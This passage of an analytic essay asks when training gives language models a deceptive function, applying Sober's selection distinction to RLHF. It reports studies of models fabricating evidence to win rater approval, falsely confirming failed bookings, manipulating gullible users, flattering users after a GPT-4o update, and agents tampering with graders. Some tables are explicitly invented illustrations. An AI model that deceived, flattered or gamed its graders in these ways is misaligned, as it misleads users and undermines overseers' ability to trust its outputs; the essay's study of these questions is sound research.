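Williams reaches a similar conclusion with an example about Poland. Suppose the government moves the capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a language model keeps answering "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people would write, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The answer itself doesn't determine which task the model has, so Williams looks to its training. Only RLHF selects answers for what they mean, so only a model with that further training has the task of naming the capital.

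Others think pretraining may select for more than the ability to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook, so training on prediction may select for the ability to keep track of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that the best way to predict the next move in a record of a game may be to learn the rules. Williams accepts that a pretrained model could contain such mechanisms, but would still measure its success by how probable its words are. Even if pretraining does select for these mechanisms, it does so because they improve predictions, regardless of what a reader comes to believe.

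Even if preference training selects on meaning, it does not necessarily favor honesty, because what an answer means can be false. A rater who approves of an answer that describes an invented medical trial is also responding to its meaning. She believes the trial took place, and she would not have believed this if the answer had been in a language she couldn't read. This kind of deception therefore requires selection on meaning.

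Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion also requires that the scores depend on the facts, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. In their list of reasons to doubt that models represent the world, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the later phase of training less charitably, as teaching a model to tell people what they want to hear.

Which description fits a given model depends partly on how often its raters catch falsehoods. In the medical example, the convincing falsehood earned 0.9 and the true answer 0.7. Suppose the raters start checking some answers and give the falsehood a reward of 0 whenever they catch it. If they catch it less than about 22% of the time, it still has the highest average reward, and training without a drift penalty will eventually make it the model's usual answer. If they catch it more often, the true answer will become the usual one, even though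 the raters' instructions and the equation are the same.

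## Telling what training selected for from what came along with it

A convincing falsehood usually has several features a rater might like, such as fluency, confidence and plenty of figures, and it may also leave the rater believing something false. Training that makes such answers more common makes all of these more common together. The answers have a deceptive function only if the false belief helped them earn their reward.

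### Sober's sorting toy

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the philosopher Sober explains the distinction with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Disks divide the inside into levels, with smaller holes in each disk from top to bottom. If someone turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it upright and shakes it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle, and the green ones fall to the bottom.

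Every ball at the bottom is green, but the balls fell through because they are small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green one would not have. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size.

He defines the same terms for living things. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, and selection for the trait only when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Biologists know several ways a trait can spread without selection for it. A gene may have two effects, only one of which is useful, or a useless gene may lie close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Shared weights can similarly lead a language model to acquire traits that training did not select for.

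### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denies that natural selection can support this distinction. Suppose that all the small black things flying around a pond are flies. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small black things then catch the same meals and leave equally many offspring. Fodor argues that nothing in natural selection can make it true that the frogs were selected for one habit rather than the other. Such a claim depends on what would have happened if most of the black things had been, say, pellets.

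Fodor considers two things that might settle which traits were selected for and which came along with them. The first is a mind that does the selecting. In his example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the plants that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots. She selects for price rather than roots because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind to settle the question this way. The second is a set of laws about which traits are fitter. Fodor thinks there are none, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the circumstances.

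Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that selection for a trait is a causal relation, so it doesn't require a mind. He also thinks biology has suitable laws, provided they specify the circumstances. Fodor had granted that the toy's mechanism determines what it sorts for, and Sober asks why nature shouldn't contain such mechanisms too. In a later book, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini wrote that one might equally say the toy sorts by colour, but a page earlier, as Sober points out, they had written that what the toy does is independent of colour.

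They also accepted that someone who gets tipsy on whiskey with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by leaving out each in turn. Sober answers that biologists do the same with traits. They could muffle a heart while it keeps pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise. When two genes always occur together in nature, researchers can disable either one in the laboratory. Experimenters use their minds to find these causes, which were already operating without them.

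Sober's reply is enough for preference training, where researchers know much of the mechanism. The training software responds only to the score, so researchers need to find out what caused the score. They can do this by showing the same answers to new raters under different conditions.

Training also has people in Granny's position, but raters' and developers' good intentions don't determine what training selects for. On Sober's causal definition, raters who want true answers select for whatever made them approve, which may be that an answer seems true.

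### Correcting the rater's belief

To test whether an answer earned its reward by misleading the rater, researchers can correct the rater's belief and see whether the answer keeps its advantage. They should use questions the model cannot solve, so that none of the approval is for being right. For each question, they collect a plausible wrong answer and an honest admission of failure, then show both to ordinary raters and to raters who have the answer key.

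The approval rates below are invented.

| Raters | Plausible wrong answer | Admission of failure | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| With the answer key | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Both groups read the same text, with the same fluency and figures. When the answer key changed what the raters believed, the wrong answer lost its whole advantage. So the advantage depended on raters believing the wrong answer was right.

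The reversal would also change the effect of training. Training on the ordinary raters' judgments would make the wrong answer more common, while training on judgments corrected with the key would make it slightly rarer. If the model gives each answer half the time, the policy gradient for the wrong answer's logit is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.45) = +0.125 with the ordinary judgments and 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.025 with the corrected ones.

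If each rate came from 100 independent ratings, the drop in the advantage from +0.5 to −0.1 would be more than seven standard errors. The final −0.1 would be only about two standard errors below zero, but the conclusion requires the advantage to disappear, not to become negative.

An answer key may do more than correct one belief. It could make raters stricter about everything, but then their approval of the admissions should have fallen too, and it stayed at 0.2. It could also lead raters to compare each answer with the key and ignore the writing. Researchers could check this by giving raters correct answers, half well written and half badly written. If raters with the key prefer the well-written ones, they still care about style.

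The result may also fall between the extremes. If approval of the wrong answer dropped only to 0.5, its advantage would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3. The false belief would account for 0.2, and the other 0.3 would come from something raters like even in an answer they know is wrong. Eyespots could likewise protect a moth partly because they look like eyes and partly because they are bold markings.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, distinguishes falsehood from misleading others in a finished model. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system announces that it will trade and will not admit doing so. Nothing in the system favours the concealment because of its effect on anyone, even though the output looks like deceit.

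Shkolnikov therefore recommends comparing a false denial of a trade, which protects the gains, with a false admission of one, which brings no benefit. If a model favours only the false denial, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects its choice. In his experiments on two families of models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that might seem to explain it. Other experiments showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving.

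Changing what the recipient knows while the model is answering shows what the model responds to now. To find out what the reward responded to, we can change what the rater knows while judging. A model might fail Shkolnikov's test because it invents evidence whatever the reader knows, even though training favoured inventing evidence only because it fooled raters. The rater test is therefore the better guide to function, as long as the answers and raters resemble those used in training.

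### Guesses that earn nothing when they are wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A reader could easily believe one, and the model gives it when it could have said "I don't know".

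Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. A pretrained model has no pattern it can use to work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that it will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Right-or-wrong grading favors guessing over answering "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any guess that could be right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a question asks for a day of the year, a random guess has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

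Suppose a model guesses on questions where it has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average, all of it from the correct guesses, because wrong guesses earn the same as silence. The grader has the answer key, so it forms no false belief. On questions the model can never get right, guessing has no advantage over silence. Training on these scores therefore selects for correct answers, and the wrong guesses come along because the model cannot tell them apart from the right ones well enough.

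One can check this explanation by changing the scoring and leaving the grader's beliefs alone. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score of a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so the 30% guess has an expected score of −0.4 and the model does better to admit ignorance. If models trained under this scheme guessed less, that would support the view that correct guesses had sustained the habit. But Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, and they did not train models under the new scheme.

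Their account also depends on accurate grading. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these may sometimes accept a bluff. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of the wrong guesses in the example. Each guess then earns, on average, 0.30 points from right answers and 0.07 from wrong answers the grader accepts. Those 0.07 points come from the grader's mistakes about the answer, but whether they also come from a false state in the grader depends on whether it represents anything.

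Human raters without a key may make this mistake much more often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. This would match the first row of the invented table. Without the second row, though, we can't tell whether the annotators believed the fabrications or just preferred the style.

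An output can be called a hallucination whether or not it is deceptive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three explanations for why models hallucinate: the one from Kalai and colleagues, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and the effects of human feedback. Human feedback is the most likely of the three to give a hallucination a deceptive function, because it involves raters who can be misled.

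### Deceptive answers after training on something else

Sometimes training makes deceptive answers more common without rewarding any of them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect.

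According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues' most striking figures came from eight questions they had picked afterwards because the results were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with larger sets of questions. Training on insecure code raised the model's deception score by 23.1 percentage points, a larger increase than on any of their other five measures. They then tested 12 openly available models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned in both runs.

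*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it compared, including GPT-4o and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. This is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that large models are more susceptible.

The correct-the-rater test doesn't apply here, because supervised fine-tuning makes the example code more probable whatever anyone believes about it. No one judged the model's answers to the unrelated questions, so those answers cannot have been rewarded for misleading someone. Flawed code handed over without a warning may already be deceptive, in which case training taught deception directly. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest something like this to explain why deception rose most. Even then, the model would have copied the deception from the examples, and training would not have selected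 it for misleading people.

Training a model on bad advice in one subject can lead it to give harmful advice in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

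Wang and colleagues then looked for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If bad car advice and malicious answers both depend on this feature, training a model to give bad car advice would also make it give more malicious answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that narrow fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

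Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This training selected for false answers, but still not for misleading anyone. The grader rewarded answers it classified as wrong, so a wrong answer that it misclassified as right would have lost the reward.

Their experiment with real coding tasks is harder to classify. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. If the scoring involved a checker with something like a false belief, part of this deception might resemble what training had rewarded. Researchers would have to find out why the exploits scored well before calling the deception a by-product.

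Stopping training early can separate the narrow skill of writing insecure code from the misalignment, because a model can learn most of the task before it becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task, with a range from 75% to 100%.

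However, the last part of the learning may be harder to separate from misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at the same or a lower training loss. Misalignment may come with the final improvements without being selected for, as a heart's thumping comes with its pumping.

Later training can also leave a by-product that looks strategic. Wang and colleagues report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers behaved well on the standard test, yet gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when a coding instruction came first. The harmless examples may have changed its behaviour more in ordinary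 conversation than in the coding context where it had learned the misaligned behaviour. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the model learned to hide its misalignment from testers, and no tester's false belief played any part in the training.

### When misleading and pleasing go together

Suppose a model tells a worried rater that a mole is harmless when it isn't. She believes it, feels relieved and approves the answer. Every such answer that misleads her also pleases her, so one could say that training selected for pleasing raters and that the false belief was a by-product.

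If the two effects were independent, an experiment could separate them. For example, she might like the gentle tone and approve just as much if she knew the mole was dangerous. But if she is relieved only because she believes the answer, correcting her belief also removes the relief. The answer then pleases her *by* misleading her, and both effects helped earn the reward.

The same thing happens in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The animal takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Each of these effects helped the gene spread, so none is a side effect like the heart's noise. Philosophers disagree about whether only one of them is the trait's function or all of them are. Sober's distinction doesn't resolve this, because there was selection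 for every effect.

In the case of the worried rater, the working definition of functional deception requires only that causing false states is one of the effects that explain why the disposition exists, even if a later benefit also helps explain it. A firefly's false reply also exists because it brings in food, which it does by misleading males. If the later benefit cancelled the deceptive function, the firefly's reply would not be deceptive either.

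It may also be unclear which false belief led a rater to reward an output. A rater who accepts a clinical trial the model invented may believe both that a drug is effective and that the model knows a lot about medicine. Giving the rater an answer key would probably correct both beliefs at once. The verdict of deception would be the same either way, but researchers wouldn't know which belief the output has the function of producing unless they could correct one without the other.

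How we describe the disposition can matter more. In another invented example, a model can solve 80% of its training questions. On these, a persuasive style raises approval by 0.2 because it helps raters recognise correct answers. On the other 20%, it raises approval by 0.5 because it makes raters believe wrong answers. Averaged over all the questions, the style raises approval by 0.16 through true beliefs and by 0.10 through false ones.

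"Writing persuasively" therefore owes most of its advantage to informing raters, just as guessing owes its advantage to correct guesses, whereas "inventing evidence when there is no solution" owes all of its advantage to misleading them. Sober's definition sets no minimum share, so it doesn't settle whether the broader habit is deceptive. Researchers can at least test whether the narrower habit exists by comparing how often the model invents evidence on questions it can and cannot solve. If the rates are similar, there is little reason to treat the unsolved questions separately. If the model invents evidence mainly when it has no solution, the narrower description fits better, which supports calling the behavior deceptive.

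## Identifying who is deceived: raters in training, users after release

The worried rater helped to train the model, because her approval made reassuring answers about moles more likely. Now suppose that someone with a similar mole asks the released model and believes the same answer. His belief comes too late to affect the training. The working definition doesn't say which receivers count, and there are three plausible answers:

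- Only raters count, because only their beliefs affected the reward. Misled users are a side effect.
- Anyone in the raters' position counts, meaning anyone who can't check the answer for the same reason that they couldn't.
- Users count only if users' own reactions supplied the reward.

### A robot that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a robot's behaviour and picked the better one. These choices trained a reward model, also called a reward predictor. People kept judging new clips as the robot improved. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

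Another robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its manipulator between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The receivers here were the evaluators, who falsely believed that the robot was holding the object and therefore preferred the clip. The repair supports this account because the lines changed what the evaluators could see. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot fooled them before or after the repair.

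### Receivers who took no part in training

Suppose a visitor watches the finished robot through the same camera, without the white lines, and thinks it has grasped the object. Biologists don't limit a function to the individuals whose responses shaped it, so the robot could count as deceiving the visitor as well as the raters. False replies spread among a *Photuris* female's ancestors because earlier males fell for them. Her reply still has the function of luring the male she eats now, because he responds to it as they did.

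Whether a user is the same kind of receiver as a rater, as tonight's male is the same kind as the earlier males, depends on which feature of the raters made the deception possible. The robot's behaviour worked on the evaluators because they saw the scene from one angle and couldn't judge depth, not because they were evaluators. A visitor at the same camera has the same limitation, but someone who sees the robot from the side does not.

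Researchers could look for the corresponding feature in a language model's raters. Suppose a made-up clinical trial convinces 65% of raters and 60% of users when they can't look it up, but only 15% of raters and 20% of users when they have a search tool. Being unable to check then matters much more than being a rater. If the false belief also earned the reward, training favoured the made-up trial for its effect on people who can't check, including many users.

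The same reasoning excludes some people who end up with false beliefs. An entomologist who sees a *Photuris* reply and writes "*Photinus* female" in her notebook is mistaken, but the reply didn't spread by fooling entomologists. Similarly, a user might mistake a model's short story for a news report. That mistake is a side effect unless similar mistakes won approval in training.

It seems too strict to say that outputs have the function of deceiving users only if users' own reactions supplied the reward, because a rater and a user may read the same words, lack the same information and form the same belief. But the strict view is right when an answer exploits a weakness that users have and raters don't. A paid rater comparing two answers about grief, for example, is probably not grieving. If an answer misleads only grieving people, the raters' approval can't have selected for that effect.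 Misleading them could be the answer's function only if the reward came from users.

### Misled evaluators who did not supply the reward

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people who evaluated the finished models had not provided the judgments used to train the reward models, so they were closer to users than to raters. The table shows where the reward came from in each setup and how the evaluators' judgments changed.

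| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | A reward model trained on judgments of arguments by people and GPT-4 | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions about passages | A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena users' preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

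Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. Wen and colleagues gave the evaluators good reason to try, paying $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes on them. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setup, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

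For the two setups with reward models, we would expect this if training had favoured whatever convinces people who can't check properly, whoever they are. But the researchers did not vary the evaluators' time or ability, so they can't say which limitation mattered.

Chandna and colleagues' re-run of the Chatbot Arena setup, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, makes it harder to say what the false belief was. Their trained model gave the same letter, A or B, as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question. If the original model did much the same, a rater who trusted its invented quotations would have been wrong about the answer in about half the cases and wrong about what the passage says in all of them. The false belief about the passage is the better candidate for what the quotations had the function of producing, because the reward did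 not depend on whether the answer was right.

Chandna and colleagues also report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as a realistic feature of human evaluation, since people in a hurry can't check a long text either. That defence fits the view that anyone in the raters' position counts as deceived. But it limits the result to readers who are about as unable to check the text, which excludes a user who has the passage open and an hour to spare.

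### Whether a reward model can be misled

During most of preference training, a reward model is the immediate receiver of the model's answers, and deception requires the receiver to be in a false state.

Artiga and Paternotte mention a simple theory of representation in which what a state represents depends on its function. A reward model's function is to predict raters' approval, so on this theory its score represents that approval rather than the truth of the answer. The score is false only when raters would not approve. The figures in this table are invented.

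| Answer | Reward model's score | Raters' approval | Approval by raters with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a made-up trial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Repeats stock phrases | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Admits ignorance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training would favour the made-up trial and the stock phrases equally. The score for the made-up trial correctly predicts that raters would approve of it, and the raters are the ones who hold a false belief. The score for the stock phrases wrongly predicts approval, but the phrases fool no person. If they became common because of such scores, one could say that they have the function of causing a false state in the reward model. They would not have the function of deceiving users, who would just see a bad answer. Wen and colleagues cite a real example of high scores without misled readers, in which a program learned to write summaries that did well on an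 automatic measure but were barely readable.

A large reward model might also have internal states about the subject of an answer, such as whether a trial took place. It could then be misled much as a person is. The reward models in the passage experiments are poor candidates for this because they never saw the passages, so nothing in their training could have given them a state whose function was to track what a passage said.

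An accurate reward model can therefore pass on the effects of a false belief without having one, because it learned from people whom earlier answers had misled. But the model being trained may not have written those answers. For one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, people had judged arguments written by other people and by GPT-4. Invented evidence may have convinced those judges, but the trained model's own invented evidence had not convinced anyone before training ended. Philosophers who think that functions require copying could deny that the model's disposition has the function of misleading people, since none of its earlier outputs had misled anyone. On a looser reading of Wright's formula, it is enough that the model invents evidence because evidence of that kind convinces people. The claim that the disposition has this function is safer when people judge the model's own outputs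 during training and the reward model learns from those judgments, as happened with the 2017 robot.

Software tests are a clearer case. In the programming setup, a wrong program that passed its two tests did return the right results for those inputs, so it passed without misleading anyone. The tests imitated human checking well, since their results correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. Even so, nobody's false belief earned any reward during that training. The misled evaluators look like a side effect, although this setup raised approval more than the others did.

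The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and evaluators came to rely on their own simple tests. The tests used for the reward run a program without anyone reading it, so tangled code can't have raised the reward by confusing people. Chandna and colleagues suggest that a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code.

Misleading a grader also differs from tampering with it. An agent that overwrites its own score has tampered with the grading but hasn't deceived the grader, because it hasn't put the grader into a false state. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.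 Brennan and colleagues point out that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired this behaviour.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Some developers use a language model to simulate an audience. The simulated audience writes out its reasons, so researchers can examine more than a score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. For each of 1,024 products, the model being trained wrote two sales pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most of them preferred. They did the same with candidates' biographies and with news articles, and tried a version of the training in which the model learned to predict the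 audience's comments.

They then had GPT-4o compare new messages with the original descriptions, biographies and articles to find false claims. The table gives the results of the simpler training. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Trained model's win rate | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
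| Qwen, sales | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama, sales | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Llama, elections | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama, social media | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

El and Zou describe a bargain that trades honesty for success. Their summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% under training that used comments. False claims became more common in five of the six table rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

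The table doesn't show a simple link between false claims and winning, even though the simulated audience saw only the messages and might have been won over by false claims it couldn't check. Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half while its win rate hardly changed, and Llama won more readers on social media while making fewer false claims.

The way training messages were selected also limits how much the audience's choices could explain. Training used only the message the audience chose from each pair. If 1.66% of Qwen's posts contained false claims, such posts could have made up at most 3.32% of the chosen ones, even if the audience had chosen every one of them. After training, the model made false claims in 3.97% of its posts. Unless the posts used in training were false more often than the ones El and Zou tested, something besides the audience's preference for false posts must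 have contributed. Perhaps the model learned a livelier style that, through shared weights, also led it to invent details. The rises in the election task are small enough for the audience's choices to explain them, if the audience chose false messages over their alternatives a little over 60% of the time.

Researchers could check the records of those contests to see whether they did. They could also give the simulated customers the real product description, as in the correct-the-rater test, and see whether false pitches lose their advantage. The customers' comments would help too. If a customer chose a pitch because "it is waterproof", and the product isn't, the comment links the false claim to the choice. It remains an open question whether GPT-4o mini believes anything when it plays a customer, but in this case it at least produces a false statement that matters to the outcome.

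When El and Zou checked one result with people, participants said in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that the trained Llama model's sales text would make them more likely to buy. The text therefore appealed to real people as well as simulated customers. Since only about 2.6% of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, most of the appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation.

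### When users' reactions are the reward

Developers can also train on users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what behaviour this might favour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users, partly because an experiment with real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of a Llama model and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

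In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This comes closer to functional deception than anything else in the study, because users give good feedback as a result of falsely believing that they have a booking. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training, the false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. A user who gives up a trip for that reason may have no false belief.

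In the personal-advice settings, it is less clear that anyone was deceived. Some users told a simulated therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. These users may have wanted permission and may not have come to believe anything false. Other users were undecided, and the model learned not to mention the bad consequences to them, which may only have kept them ignorant.

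Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users responsive to harmful encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. The training had in effect recruited a cue about the user, in Dretske's sense. Other consistent differences between the users also worked, so the background did not have to say that the user was gullible.

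If a model has no information about who will judge its answer, it can't adapt to raters in this way and can only learn what works on them on average. User feedback can therefore give a disposition a narrower function that concerns one kind of user, and raters unlike those users may never see the behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change in these models either.

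The reactions in this study came from language models told how to react, so it shows what such rewards would favour but not how many real users react that way. Chandna and colleagues, including a lead researcher on the user-feedback study, say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in released products.

### The GPT-4o update: misled or pleased

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy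 in check. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to follow the users' response.

In this case users' reactions were part of the reward, so users count as receivers even on the strictest view. It is much less clear what false state they were in, if any, because a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked the answer. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that phrase describes the answers rather than what users believed.

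Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. Like the worried rater, she might approve because she believes the answer, or she might enjoy the praise while assuming the model says this to everybody. To find out which, researchers could tell users that the model praises every plan and then ask them to rate the praise. If ratings hardly fell, users had enjoyed the praise without believing it, but if ratings fell to the level of honest criticism, users had preferred the praise because they believed it.

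Agreement is harder to test than praise. A user who thinks that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon asks the model to confirm it, and the model does. The correct-the-rater test may wrongly suggest deception here. The user would not reward the answer if researchers had corrected his belief beforehand, but he held that belief before he asked, and he may have rewarded the model simply for agreeing with him, as he would have if he had been right. The answer contributes to deception only if it sustained a belief that would otherwise have weakened, and if the reward depended on that effect. Researchers would need to measure what users believe with and without the answer, as well as how they rate it.

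OpenAI's accounts report no such measurements. They support the claim that training favoured answers users liked, and they make it likely that some users formed false beliefs about themselves or their plans. They don't show that users gave answers a thumbs-up because of those beliefs.

### What raters are supposed to judge

Raters' approval is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because raters may not be reporting what they believe. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, give independent evidence about facts or a community's views, or have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

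A rater who is extending the designers' judgments might approve an answer because company guidelines favour answers with citations, even if she suspects the citation is made up. Her approval then rewards the made-up citation, though she has no false belief about it. If the instructions instead ask her whether the answer is true, given what she knows, her approval reports what she believes. If she is there to represent the public's view of whether a chatbot should discuss some political dispute, there may be no fact for her to be wrong about, though a false claim in the answer could still sway her.

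Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne quotes OpenAI's guidance from an early RLHF project, which told raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that as asking her to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. OpenAI also wanted raters who agreed with the project's researchers at least 75% of the time. Since a rater's approval could mean several things in a case like this, one would have to ask the raters what they believed.

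For factual accuracy, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, Coyne recommends treating raters as sources of evidence and choosing people with relevant knowledge. That would also change who counts as being in the raters' position. If pharmacists approve an answer that gives a wrong dose, training has favoured something that convinces pharmacists, and most patients are easier to convince. With untrained raters, training may favour errors that mislead patients but that any pharmacist would notice.

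Coyne leaves open whether confusion about raters' roles helps to explain sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings might be an example of such confusion. A user has some standing to decide what tone she prefers, but her liking an answer is poor evidence that it is true, and the model can't learn from a single reward whether she approved of the answer's tone or its accuracy. Still, the role designers intend for raters does not settle a disposition's function. If a rater approved an output because of a false belief, that remains the case whatever the rater was meant to represent.

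### Naming the receiver, the false state and the route

A judge who suspects a disposition of being deceptive can work through three steps.

1. **Name the receiver.** Find out whose reaction produced the reward, and which limitation allowed the output to mislead them. For a reward model, this usually means going back to the people whose judgments trained it.
2. **Write the false state as a sentence**, such as "this trial took place". Check that receivers hold it more often, or more firmly, after reading the output than without it.
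3. **Trace the route from that state to the reward.** Show that receivers approved because they were in the false state, and that their approval reached the software that changed the weights.

Users then count as deceived if they share the raters' limitation and the same kind of output gives them the same kind of false belief.

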